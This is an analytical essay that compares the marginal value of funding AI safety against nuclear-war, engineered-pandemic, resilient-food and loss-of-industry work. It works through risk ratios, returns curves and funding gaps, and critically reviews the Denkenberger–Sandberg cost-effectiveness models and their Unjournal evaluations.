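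In an earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so neither number is typical.

Nuclear estimates also have problems. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance to a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. In a later study, described in PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance to one killing over 10 million people by 2045. The far worse event got the higher probability, and five extra years can't explain that. The forecasters and the questions differed, but the mismatch is a reason not to read much into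 a twofold difference between nuclear forecasts.

Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, about five years after finishing the text of *The Precipice*. He thought nuclear risk had risen, while the changes in AI and pandemic risk were mixed. If nuclear risk had doubled and AI risk had stayed the same, his ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk would fall from 100 to 50.

The way a survey asks about a risk can affect the answers more than who is asked. A reader of the tournament report noticed that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less prone to it. The ratios would still be right if everyone's answers were wrong by the same factor, but not if the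 effect were stronger for the smallest risks, such as the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pandemics.

### Which field gets the next dollar

When both fields share a returns curve, the break-even gap is the risk ratio raised to the power 1/η, where η is the curvature:

| Comparison | Risk ratio | Break-even gap, η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, Ord | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
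| Nuclear war, experts | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 5.1 | 26 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Engineered pandemic, Ord | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Engineered pandemic, experts | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 38 | 1,400 | 38 | 6.2 |

The next table compares these with the actual funding gaps. The narrow gap counts only philanthropy in 2026, and is 38 for nuclear risk (using the higher nuclear total of $42 million) and 8 for biological risk. The broad gap adds government work, and is 0.73 for nuclear risk and 1 for biological risk if governments spend $1.5 billion on work relevant to the worst pandemics. Each cell shows the field where the next dollar does more good, and how many times more.

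| Comparison | Narrow, η = 0.5 | Narrow, η = 1 | Narrow, η = 2 | Broad, all three values of η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, Ord | AI, 16 | AI, 2.6 | Nuclear, 15 | AI, 120–190 |
| Nuclear war, experts | Nuclear, 1.1 | Nuclear, 7 | Nuclear, 270 | AI, 6–10 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | Nuclear, 1.2 | Nuclear, 7.4 | Nuclear, 280 | AI, 6–10 |
| Engineered pandemic, Ord | AI, 1.1 | Biology, 2.7 | Biology, 21 | AI, 3 |
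| Engineered pandemic, experts | AI, 1.1 | Biology, 2.7 | Biology, 21 | AI, 3 |
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | AI, 13 | AI, 4.8 | Biology, 1.7 | AI, 38 |

The smaller field wins 12 of the 18 comparisons on the narrow count, while AI safety wins all 18 on the broad count. Using the lower nuclear total of $27 million, which makes the narrow gap 59, doesn't change any winner.

Under logarithmic returns, Ord's risk estimates favour AI safety over nuclear work, while the tournament's estimates favour nuclear work. Ord puts AI risk at 100 times nuclear risk, which outweighs the 38-fold gap in resources. The tournament's ratio is about 5, so the same gap makes nuclear work about seven times as valuable at the margin. For engineered pandemics, the estimates of Ord and the tournament's experts favour pandemic work, while the superforecasters' estimates favour AI safety.

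Several of the wins are too narrow to be reliable. At η = 0.5, an error of about 20% in the relative tractability of the two fields could change four of the six winners, and a twentyfold error could change all six. Also at η = 0.5, using either the AGI figures or the 2025 funding gap of 12–18 would switch the winner from nuclear work to AI safety for both tournament groups.

The largest numbers also deserve little trust. The nuclear field's advantage of 280 requires that no amount of further money could remove more than about 2.6% of AI risk. The earlier example with η = 2 and a shared curve also required a low limit on what AI safety can still achieve.

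### A critical mass and a rising curve

Suppose nuclear work and AI safety both follow the S-curve from the section on critical mass, where half the risk is gone once spending reaches a threshold. If that threshold is $100 million, the nuclear field's $42 million puts it on the steep part of the curve, while AI safety is far past the steep part. The next dollar spent on nuclear work then removes about 1,250 times as large a share of nuclear risk as the next dollar spent on AI safety removes of AI risk, so it does about 13 times as much good even on Ord's figures.

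With a threshold of $1 billion, the nuclear field is still near the bottom of the curve, and its next dollar removes only a third as large a share of nuclear risk as AI safety's next dollar removes of AI risk. The next dollar therefore does 300 times as much good in AI safety as in nuclear work on Ord's figures, and about 15 times as much on the superforecasters'. Under all three earlier curves, nuclear work came out ahead on the superforecasters' figures.

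That second case is hard to combine with the narrow count, though. If nuclear work needs $1 billion a year for inspectors, monitoring equipment and trained negotiators, governments may already pay for much of it. A philanthropist would then be adding money to a field well past its threshold. The argument works better for something governments don't provide, such as independent advocacy, but anyone making it would need to explain why advocacy needs $1 billion a year.

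Suppose biosecurity spending is $200 million a year and has increasing returns, so that the share of pandemic risk removed grows with the square of spending and reaches 20% at $1 billion. Suppose also that each doubling of AI safety spending, now $1.6 billion, removes 10% of AI risk. On Ord's figures, the next $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0009 percentage points in AI safety and 0.00027 in biosecurity, which makes it 3.4 times as effective in AI safety.

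With a grant of $800 million, biosecurity moves slightly ahead of AI safety. The grant would bring biosecurity funding to $1 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.585 for AI safety. If biosecurity had logarithmic returns instead, with each doubling of funding removing 10% of the risk, the same grant would lower the chance by 0.77 points. Increasing returns would therefore make the next dollar to biosecurity less effective than logarithmic returns would and, in this example, wouldn't make the large grant any more effective.

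### The input that changes most answers

Switching from the narrow count to the broad one changes the winner in 12 of 18 cases. Raising η from 0.5 to 2 changes it in 4 of 12, all on the narrow count. Using the superforecasters' estimates instead of Ord's changes it in 3 of 12, and using the experts' estimates instead of Ord's changes it in 2 of 12. Even if the other field were ten times as tractable as AI safety at the same point on the curve, only 15 of the 36 results would change.

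Which spending is counted matters most here, mainly because it changes the nuclear gap from 38 to 0.73, a factor of 52. The AI–nuclear risk ratio varies by a factor of only about 20 between Ord and the tournament.

The two counts are extremes, however. If each dollar of US civilian nuclear work reduces existential risk a tenth as much as a philanthropic dollar, the funding gap is about sixfold. AI safety then has the higher marginal return at every curvature on Ord's figures. On either tournament group's figures, the marginal return to AI safety is about twice that of nuclear work at η = 0.5, but the return to nuclear work is slightly higher at η = 1 and about seven times as high at η = 2.

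For biology, governments could change the logarithmic result by spending far less than $1.5 billion. With Ord's ratio of 3, about $370 million of relevant work would make marginal returns in the two fields equal. At η = 2, it would take about $780 million. Showing that relevant public spending is clearly above or below those amounts would do more to settle the comparison than another survey of extinction probabilities.

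Counting past spending can affect the result as much as counting government spending. If we count all philanthropy to date, the funding gap between AI safety and nuclear work is only a factor of about 1.8, and AI safety comes out ahead in every comparison with nuclear work, even without government money. If we discount old nuclear work by 10% a year, the gap is a factor of nearly 8, and the tournament's figures again favour nuclear work at η = 1 and η = 2.

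### Surviving the other risks

Preventing a nuclear catastrophe secures humanity's future only if nothing else destroys it. If AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe anyway, work to prevent nuclear war is worth less. Nuclear risk also reduces the value of AI safety work, but not by much, because the risk is small.

If the two risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is (1 − AI risk) × (1 − nuclear risk). Lowering nuclear risk by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of survival by (1 − AI risk) percentage points. The risk ratio has to be multiplied by

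(1 − other risk) ÷ (1 − AI risk)

This is the same as using odds instead of probabilities. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9 and a 90% risk has odds of 9 to 1. Any third risk, such as an asteroid impact, reduces the value of work in both fields by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

With nuclear risk held at Ord's 0.1%, the correction looks like this:

| AI risk | Risk ratio before | Risk ratio after | Break-even gap at η = 2, before | Break-even gap at η = 2, after |
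|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 111 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 22 | 32 |
| 90% | 900 | 9,000 | 30 | 95 |

At 10%, the correction doesn't change which cause gets the next dollar in the earlier comparison. On Ord's figures, it raises the AI–pandemic ratio only from 3 to 3.2. At 90%, the correction is tenfold, and at η = 2 it moves the next dollar to AI safety in the comparisons with both nuclear war and pandemics, because the actual gaps are now below the break-even gaps. The break-even gap rises from 30 to 95 for nuclear war, where the actual gap is 38, and from 5.2 to 16 for pandemics, where the actual gap is 8.

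Someone with a 90% estimate may also consider AI safety less tractable. If they think catastrophe is nearly certain because the problem is too hard for researchers to solve, they might expect a doubling of spending to remove 1% of the risk, where an optimist would expect 10%. That would cancel the tenfold correction. The correction applies in full for someone who thinks the risk is high mainly because too few people are working on it.

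Reducing the nuclear figure to account for AI risk can also count that risk twice. The formula requires the chance that nuclear war would destroy humanity's future in a world where AI hadn't already done so. If a forecaster has already left out futures in which AI causes a catastrophe first, their nuclear figure is lower for that reason and shouldn't be reduced again.

Treating the two risks as independent is also a simplification. Governments that can't cooperate to prevent nuclear war may also struggle to agree on limits for dangerous AI. Suppose both risks are 1.8 times their average in a badly governed world and 0.2 times in a well-governed one, and the two worlds are equally likely. With an average AI risk of 10%, the multiplier rises only slightly, from 1.11 to about 1.2, because much of the nuclear work's benefit falls in the world where AI is more dangerous.

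### Pandemics that people make with AI

Someone could use an AI system to design a pathogen and start a pandemic with it. An analyst could count this as a biological risk, because the pathogen kills people, or as an AI risk, because the attack would have failed without AI. Forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey also disagreed about this. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they struggled to imagine one without it, while others still treated the remaining risks as largely separate.

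AI may account for a large share of pandemic risk. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of biosecurity and biology experts, the median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. On those numbers, four-fifths of the risk with such models would come from AI. An epidemic is much smaller than an existential catastrophe, so the same fraction may not apply to Ord's 1 in 30.

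Suppose that two percentage points of existential risk come from pandemics that people make with AI. Ord's total doesn't change, but the comparison does:

| How the two points are counted | AI risk | Pandemic risk | Risk ratio | Break-even gap at η = 0.5, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures unchanged | 10% | 3.3% | 3 | 9, 3, 1.7 |
| Moved from biology to AI | 12% | 1.3% | 9 | 81, 9, 3 |
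| Moved from AI to biology | 8% | 5.3% | 1.5 | 2.3, 1.5, 1.2 |
| Included in both | 12% | 3.3% | 3.6 | 13, 3.6, 1.9 |

With a funding gap of 8, moving the two points to AI puts AI safety ahead of biosecurity under logarithmic returns. Moving them to biology instead puts biosecurity ahead at η = 0.5 as well as under logarithmic returns. An analyst could therefore change which field comes out ahead just by relabeling the risk.

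Including the two points in both fields avoids this. Counting them twice would be an error in a total of all existential risk, but a comparison of marginal dollars measures how much each dollar lowers the risk, and spending in either field can lower this risk. An AI safety researcher can stop a model from helping with a weapon, and a biosecurity group can make the materials harder to obtain or an outbreak easier to contain. The winners are then the same as with Ord's original figures.

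The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives some support for counting work on both sides. Its forecasters expected two safeguards together to bring the risk back near its original level, even if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. One safeguard was checking customers and their orders for suspicious requests, and biosecurity groups can work on this without access to an AI model.

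Equal credit may still be wrong. If doubling AI safety spending removes 10% of the risk from misbehaving AI systems but only 2% of the risk from AI-made pandemics, the two points of risk from AI-made pandemics should count as 0.4 for AI safety, which makes the ratio 3.1. If biosecurity work mostly affects natural or accidental outbreaks, its credit should be reduced in the same way.

The tournament's expert figures may already mix AI risk with biological risk. Williams suggests that biorisk experts may have given high estimates partly because they were thinking of an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. If that scenario explains half of their 1%, and the AI experts hadn't counted it, moving it to the AI figure would raise the ratio of AI risk to biological risk from 3 (3% ÷ 1%) to 7 (3.5% ÷ 0.5%). If the AI experts had already counted it, the analyst should only subtract it from the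 biological figure, and the ratio would be 6 (3% ÷ 0.5%). Both ratios are below the funding gap of 8, so biosecurity would keep a slight advantage under logarithmic returns.

Spending has to be assigned by the same rule as risk. Counting half of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme under biology reduces the spending gap from a factor of 8 to 6. Under logarithmic returns, AI safety and biology would then tie at a risk ratio of 6, and AI safety would be slightly ahead at 7.

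## Published models of food and industrial catastrophes against AI safety

Two papers by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compare AI safety with work that would help people survive a catastrophe such as nuclear war. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) covers research on resilient foods, which people could still produce if smoke blocked the sun. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) covers preparations for living without electricity or factories.

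Resilient foods had received less than $1 million in total, and preparation for the loss of industry less than $100,000. The expected funding for AI safety in the studies was about $3 billion, at least 3,000 and 30,000 times as much, respectively. These ratios were far larger than those for nuclear risk or pandemics.

### What the money would pay for

A nuclear winter after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could last 5 to 10 years, and the world stores only about half a year of food. By one estimate in the food study, about 90% of the people who survived the attacks would die if the sun were blocked for five years. Resilient foods include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Funding for resilient foods would pay for research, pilot plants and planning before a disaster, but not for producing the food afterwards.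 The same preparation would help after a smaller shock that cut world harvests by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents.

An extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyber attack or nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere could shut down electricity across much of the world. A severe pandemic could do the same if too few people came to work. Farms would lose fertiliser and fuel, and food would stop reaching cities. The industry study proposes a $5 million shortwave radio network with 10 transmitters and 4,000 receivers, which 80% of the world's population could reach within a day without motor vehicles. The programme would also fund government plans and tested instructions for treating water, making hand tools and hitching animals to cars. In total it would cost about $30–50 million, compared with roughly $100 billion to protect the world's power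 grids from solar storms and nuclear pulses.

### How the models work

Both studies use *Monte Carlo* models, which draw a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculate the result. Repeating this thousands of times (up to 32,000 here) gives a spread of possible results instead of a single number. The models measure the benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential, so they count partial losses as well as extinction.

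Each study has two versions. These are the average inputs for resilient foods:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
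| Share of that loss the preparation would prevent | 30% | 30% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

In Sandberg's version, multiplying the chance of war, the loss, the share prevented and the number of years gives a gain of about 0.53% of humanity's potential. Dividing by the cost gives 0.013 percentage points per million dollars. Food shortfalls of 10% add almost nothing to this gain, but they account for more than half of the benefit in the survey version.

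Denkenberger chose most of the inputs for the survey version. The losses and the shares prevented came from a survey sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two of the study's authors. Anders Sandberg, a co-author then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the inputs for the other version.

The industry study also uses two sets of estimates. For the first, Denkenberger combined his own estimates with a poll of people who had just heard a presentation on the subject at a 2018 effective altruism conference. The poll offered only four ranges, the highest being 10% to 100%. Half of the audience chose that range for the share of humanity's potential that a global loss of industry would destroy, and the study treats each of those answers as 30%. Sandberg again supplied the second set.

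The AI safety model is adapted from one by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, using work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. The food study combines two estimates of AI risk. The first multiplies a 16% total existential risk this century by AI's 26% share, which gives about 4%, and the second is a direct estimate of 8%. Giving the first estimate two-thirds of the weight puts AI risk at about 5.4%.

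The model then assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling all their work would remove 3% of the risk. A researcher costs $6 million over a career, so 500 cost $3 billion, the spending level at which both studies value AI safety. Returns are logarithmic, so the next researcher is 1.4 times as productive as the average of the next 500. Each new researcher also adds 2.3 researchers to the eventual community, including the original one. Multiplying these averages gives a risk reduction of about 0.00017 percentage points per $1 million.

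### The results

The next table shows how many times as much good a dollar does in the smaller field as in AI safety. The percentage in brackets is the share of simulated runs in which a dollar did more good in the smaller field. The last dollar is the 100 millionth for resilient foods and roughly the 30 millionth to 50 millionth for loss of industry.

| Field and version | First dollar | Average dollar | Last dollar |
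|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey | 400 (98%) | 20 (92%) | 6 (84%) |
| Resilient foods, Sandberg | 100 (99%) | 10 (97%) | 4 (93%) |
| Loss of industry, poll | 5,000 (over 99%) | 100 (95%) | 20 (88%) |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg | 20 (99%) | 0.2 (76%) | 0.05 (50%) |

In the last row, spending on industry preparation does a fifth as much good on average as spending on AI safety, yet it does more good in 76% of runs. This can happen when one option is much less predictable than the other. Suppose a dollar always does 10 units of good in one field, while in another it does 1 unit three-quarters of the time and 200 units otherwise. The first field does more good 75% of the time, but the second does about five times as much on average.

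A funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible should care about the averages. By that standard, AI safety is the better use of the last dollar despite the 50% confidence figure, because it does 20 times as much good in expectation. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the confidence figures more reliable because a few extreme runs can dominate an average. That is a problem here. In Sandberg's version, multiplying the average inputs makes resilient foods about 75 times as good as AI safety, while the simulation makes them 10 times as good. The difference probably comes from a few runs in which AI safety has very few researchers, so each additional one achieves a great deal.

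The two versions of the industry study also differ widely. In the poll version, a 10% loss of industry would destroy 13% of humanity's potential, more than 30 times the 0.4% in Sandberg's version. For a global loss of industry, the poll implies that about $30 million of preparation would prevent 40% of the long-term damage, while Sandberg's estimate is 3%.

### First dollars and later dollars

Nobody estimated what the first dollar would achieve. The food survey asked about a programme of around $100 million, which gives only an average. The authors then used logarithmic returns to work out how much more the early dollars would do than the later ones. If total spending rises from $1 million to $101 million, the first dollar is worth about 22 times the average and the last about a fifth of it. (The text of the food study gives the first dollar as only 5 and 3 times the average in the two versions,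 but its results table implies 20 and 10, which fit the curve.)

The fall from 400 to 6 is therefore a consequence of the assumed curve and can't be evidence for it. Other curves with the same average give very different results. The next table keeps AI safety's return at its published value and uses a programme of $100 million for the survey version and $40 million for Sandberg's:

| Returns to resilient foods | Survey: first dollar | Survey: last dollar | Sandberg: first dollar | Sandberg: last dollar |
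|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing (progress grows with the square of spending) | 0.4 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Constant (η = 0) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 110 | 11 | 37 | 6 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 430 | 4.3 | 110 | 2.6 |
| Steeper (η = 2) | 2,000 | 0.2 | 410 | 0.2 |

The logarithmic row differs slightly from the published results, partly because those are rounded. With increasing returns, the first dollar does more good in AI safety, although the completed food programme would still be the better purchase. At η = 2, funding resilient foods is an excellent use of money at first but a poor one by the last dollar.

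The average is the most useful result in the food study because it stays at 20 or 10 whatever the shape of the returns curve, so a funder who could pay for the whole programme doesn't need to know the curve. For loss of industry, Sandberg's average is only 0.2, so on his inputs the case for that field depends entirely on early dollars being much more productive than later ones.

### The best next dollar and the largest justified budget

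*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a draft of the industry study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that AI safety is more important and that "more total money should be spent on it". It also reports about 99% confidence that the next dollar should go to industry preparation. Both statements can be true because the next dollar can do the most good in a very small field, even if that field would run out of good uses for money long before AI safety does.

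With logarithmic returns, a 100-fold advantage for resilient foods at $1 million is tenfold at $10 million and gone at $100 million. The same calculation for each version gives the largest total budget that the field could justify while AI safety stays at $3 billion:

| Field and version | Spent so far | First-dollar advantage | Largest justified budget | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey | $1 million | 400 | $400 million | 7.5 |
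| Resilient foods, Sandberg | $1 million | 100 | $100 million | 30 |
| Loss of industry, poll | $0.1 million | 5,000 | $500 million | 6 |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg | $0.1 million | 20 | $2 million | 1,500 |

In every version, AI safety should get at least six times as much money in total as preparation. In both industry versions, the first dollar should go to preparation, but one version justifies a budget 250 times as large as the other. Denkenberger and colleagues call a $50 million programme competitive with AI safety even on Sandberg's inputs, but this is true only if "competitive" means having a 50% chance of being better than AI safety. A funder who used Sandberg's inputs and maximised expected good should stop funding preparation at about $2 million.

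The case for spending a little is therefore much stronger than the case for the full programme. The authors also suggest using some early money to find out whether more is justified. This seems especially sensible for industry preparation, where trials with untrained people could test whether the instructions work, though not how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse.

### How hard the results are to reverse

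The robustness tests moved the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until the first dollar was more cost-effective when spent on AI safety. For resilient foods, this took three changes in the survey version of the model and five in Sandberg's. For loss of industry, it took seven in the poll version and four in Sandberg's.

These counts make the results look more secure than they are. The tests covered only the first dollar, where the smaller field starts far ahead. In Sandberg's version, one change is enough to reverse the result for the last dollar spent on resilient foods. Lowering the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.018%, the test's pessimistic value, cuts the advantage from 4 to about 0.2. The tests also kept the AI safety inputs fixed, so the counts don't show how many small changes in both fields together would reverse a result.

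There may also be only three pessimistic changes, not four. The industry study lists a cost of $5 million among the pessimistic inputs in Sandberg's version, but that is the low end of his cost range. If the study did use that figure, it made industry preparation look better, and the other three changes were enough to put AI safety ahead.

### The authors' ties to the field

Two of the four authors, Denkenberger and Ross Tieman, work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which had done nearly all the earlier work in both fields and would be an obvious recipient of new funding. ALLFED's summary of the industry study uses the result to argue that work in the area is urgent.

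ALLFED also ran the food survey, and four of its affiliates took part. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents may have overestimated both the damage from nuclear war and the benefits of resilient foods. They also note that two of the four authors have published on AI safety, which is some reassurance about the AI side of the comparison. But the food side still depends on survey answers from a very small group with a stake in the subject.

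### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, commissioned three evaluations of the food study. Bates (2023), a cost-effectiveness analyst, wrote the most critical one, *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, and gave the study an overall rating of 40 out of 100. Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, gave it 80, and Janzwood (2023), a political scientist, gave it 65 in *Evaluation 3*, according to the reviews and replies collected on Sciety's page for *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*.

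Bates objects that the study compares resilient foods only with AI safety, not with doing nothing, so a mediocre programme could look excellent just because the case for AI safety was weak. The authors reply that they could have used Open Philanthropy's estimate for its least cost-effective grants, about $200 trillion per world saved, if it had been available in time. By their calculation, resilient foods are about 10,000 times as cost-effective as those grants.

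The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the result still depends on the study's inputs for resilient foods. It also depends on how much risk AI safety work is assumed to remove. If doubling that work removed 10% of the risk instead of 3%, the advantage of the last dollar spent on resilient foods would fall from a factor of 6 to 1.8 in the survey version and from 4 to 1.2 in Sandberg's.

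Another objection concerns the returns curve. Bates reads the study as assuming that about $86 million buys the invention of a resilient food, in which case every dollar before the last few achieves nothing. He is surprised that the authors didn't test other curves. They reply that the programme combines research, planning and pilot projects, and that cheap early research already raises the chance of success. Their example is a year spent studying which resilient foods could feed the most people at the lowest cost. This is a good reason to reject a single all-or-nothing threshold, but it doesn't establish logarithmic returns.

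Bates also finds it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. He points out that the food would still have to reach people through damaged supply chains. The authors agree that their cost estimate was probably too low and say they have since raised it. They defend the overall result by noting that they left out some routes to nuclear war, including deliberate attacks and any war involving China.

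If the same benefit cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, the last dollar would lose far more of its advantage than the first. With logarithmic returns, the first dollar's advantage in the survey version falls from about 430 to 290, while the last dollar's falls from 4.3 to 0.3. A serious underestimate of the cost would therefore remove the case for finishing the work but barely affect the case for starting it.

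Bates describes Sandberg's version as a survey with one respondent, who was also a co-author. The authors reply that Sandberg didn't see the other version's inputs, though they accept that well-known earlier estimates may have influenced everyone in such a small field. Bates also criticises the lack of a discount rate, which would give less weight to costs and benefits further in the future. The authors say this is a subject for later work. Discounting would reduce the benefits in both fields, so its effect on the comparison is unclear.

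Hanea asks whether it is reasonable to model food catastrophes and AI risk as independent. The authors agree that the two interact, for example if militaries use AI to control nuclear weapons or a war destroys computer chip factories, but say modelling this was beyond the study's scope.

### Present AI safety funding and risk estimates

The food study estimated AI safety funding at about $10 million a year and suggested that resilient foods should receive more than that in the near term. Philanthropy alone now gives AI safety about $1.6 billion a year. AI safety has already received about $3.5 billion, more than the $3 billion the studies expected it to receive in total, so an additional dollar is worth less than they assumed.

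By contrast, replacing the study's 5.4% estimate of AI risk with Toby Ord's 10% makes AI safety 1.8 times as valuable. The study also assumes that advanced AI would end the useful life of food preparation, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology. If advanced AI arrives in three years, Sandberg's 75 years of benefits shrink to three.

Ord's estimate of nuclear risk makes a larger difference. Sandberg's inputs imply that nuclear war destroys an expected 0.035% of humanity's potential each year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century is about 0.001% a year, 35 times lower. The two figures aren't exactly equivalent, because the study also counts partial losses, such as worse values after a war.

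The next table applies these changes to Sandberg's version. It uses total AI safety spending of $8.3 billion if advanced AI arrives in three years and $35.5 billion if it takes 20, as in the earlier funding projections:

| Inputs | First dollar | Average dollar | Last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| AI risk of 10% | 54 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| AI risk of 10%, advanced AI in 20 years | 170 | 17 | 7 |
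| AI risk of 10%, advanced AI in 3 years | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ord's AI and nuclear risks, advanced AI in 20 years | 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ord's AI and nuclear risks, advanced AI in 3 years | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With 20 years to go, the growth of AI safety funding more than offsets the higher AI risk and the shorter life of the food preparation. With three years, resilient foods are the better use of only the first dollar, and not even of that under Ord's nuclear estimate. The first column also assumes that the field has spent only $1 million. If it has since spent $10 million, every figure in that column is ten times too high.

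The survey version would favour resilient foods more strongly, but its inputs are hard to reconcile with the study's AI model. They imply that nuclear war and food shortfalls together destroy about 0.64% of humanity's potential each year. At that rate, the loss reaches 16% in 25 years, while the AI model assumes a 16% existential risk from all causes over a century. Counting partial losses could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The respondents may not have considered what their answers implied when multiplied by the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

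The industry study doesn't report the AI risk it used, so only the effect of funding is easy to recalculate. If total AI safety spending reaches $35.5 billion and nothing else changes, Sandberg's estimate for the average dollar spent on industry preparation rises from 0.2 to 2.4 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. The estimate for the last dollar rises from 0.05 to 0.6 times as much, so that dollar would still do more good in AI safety.
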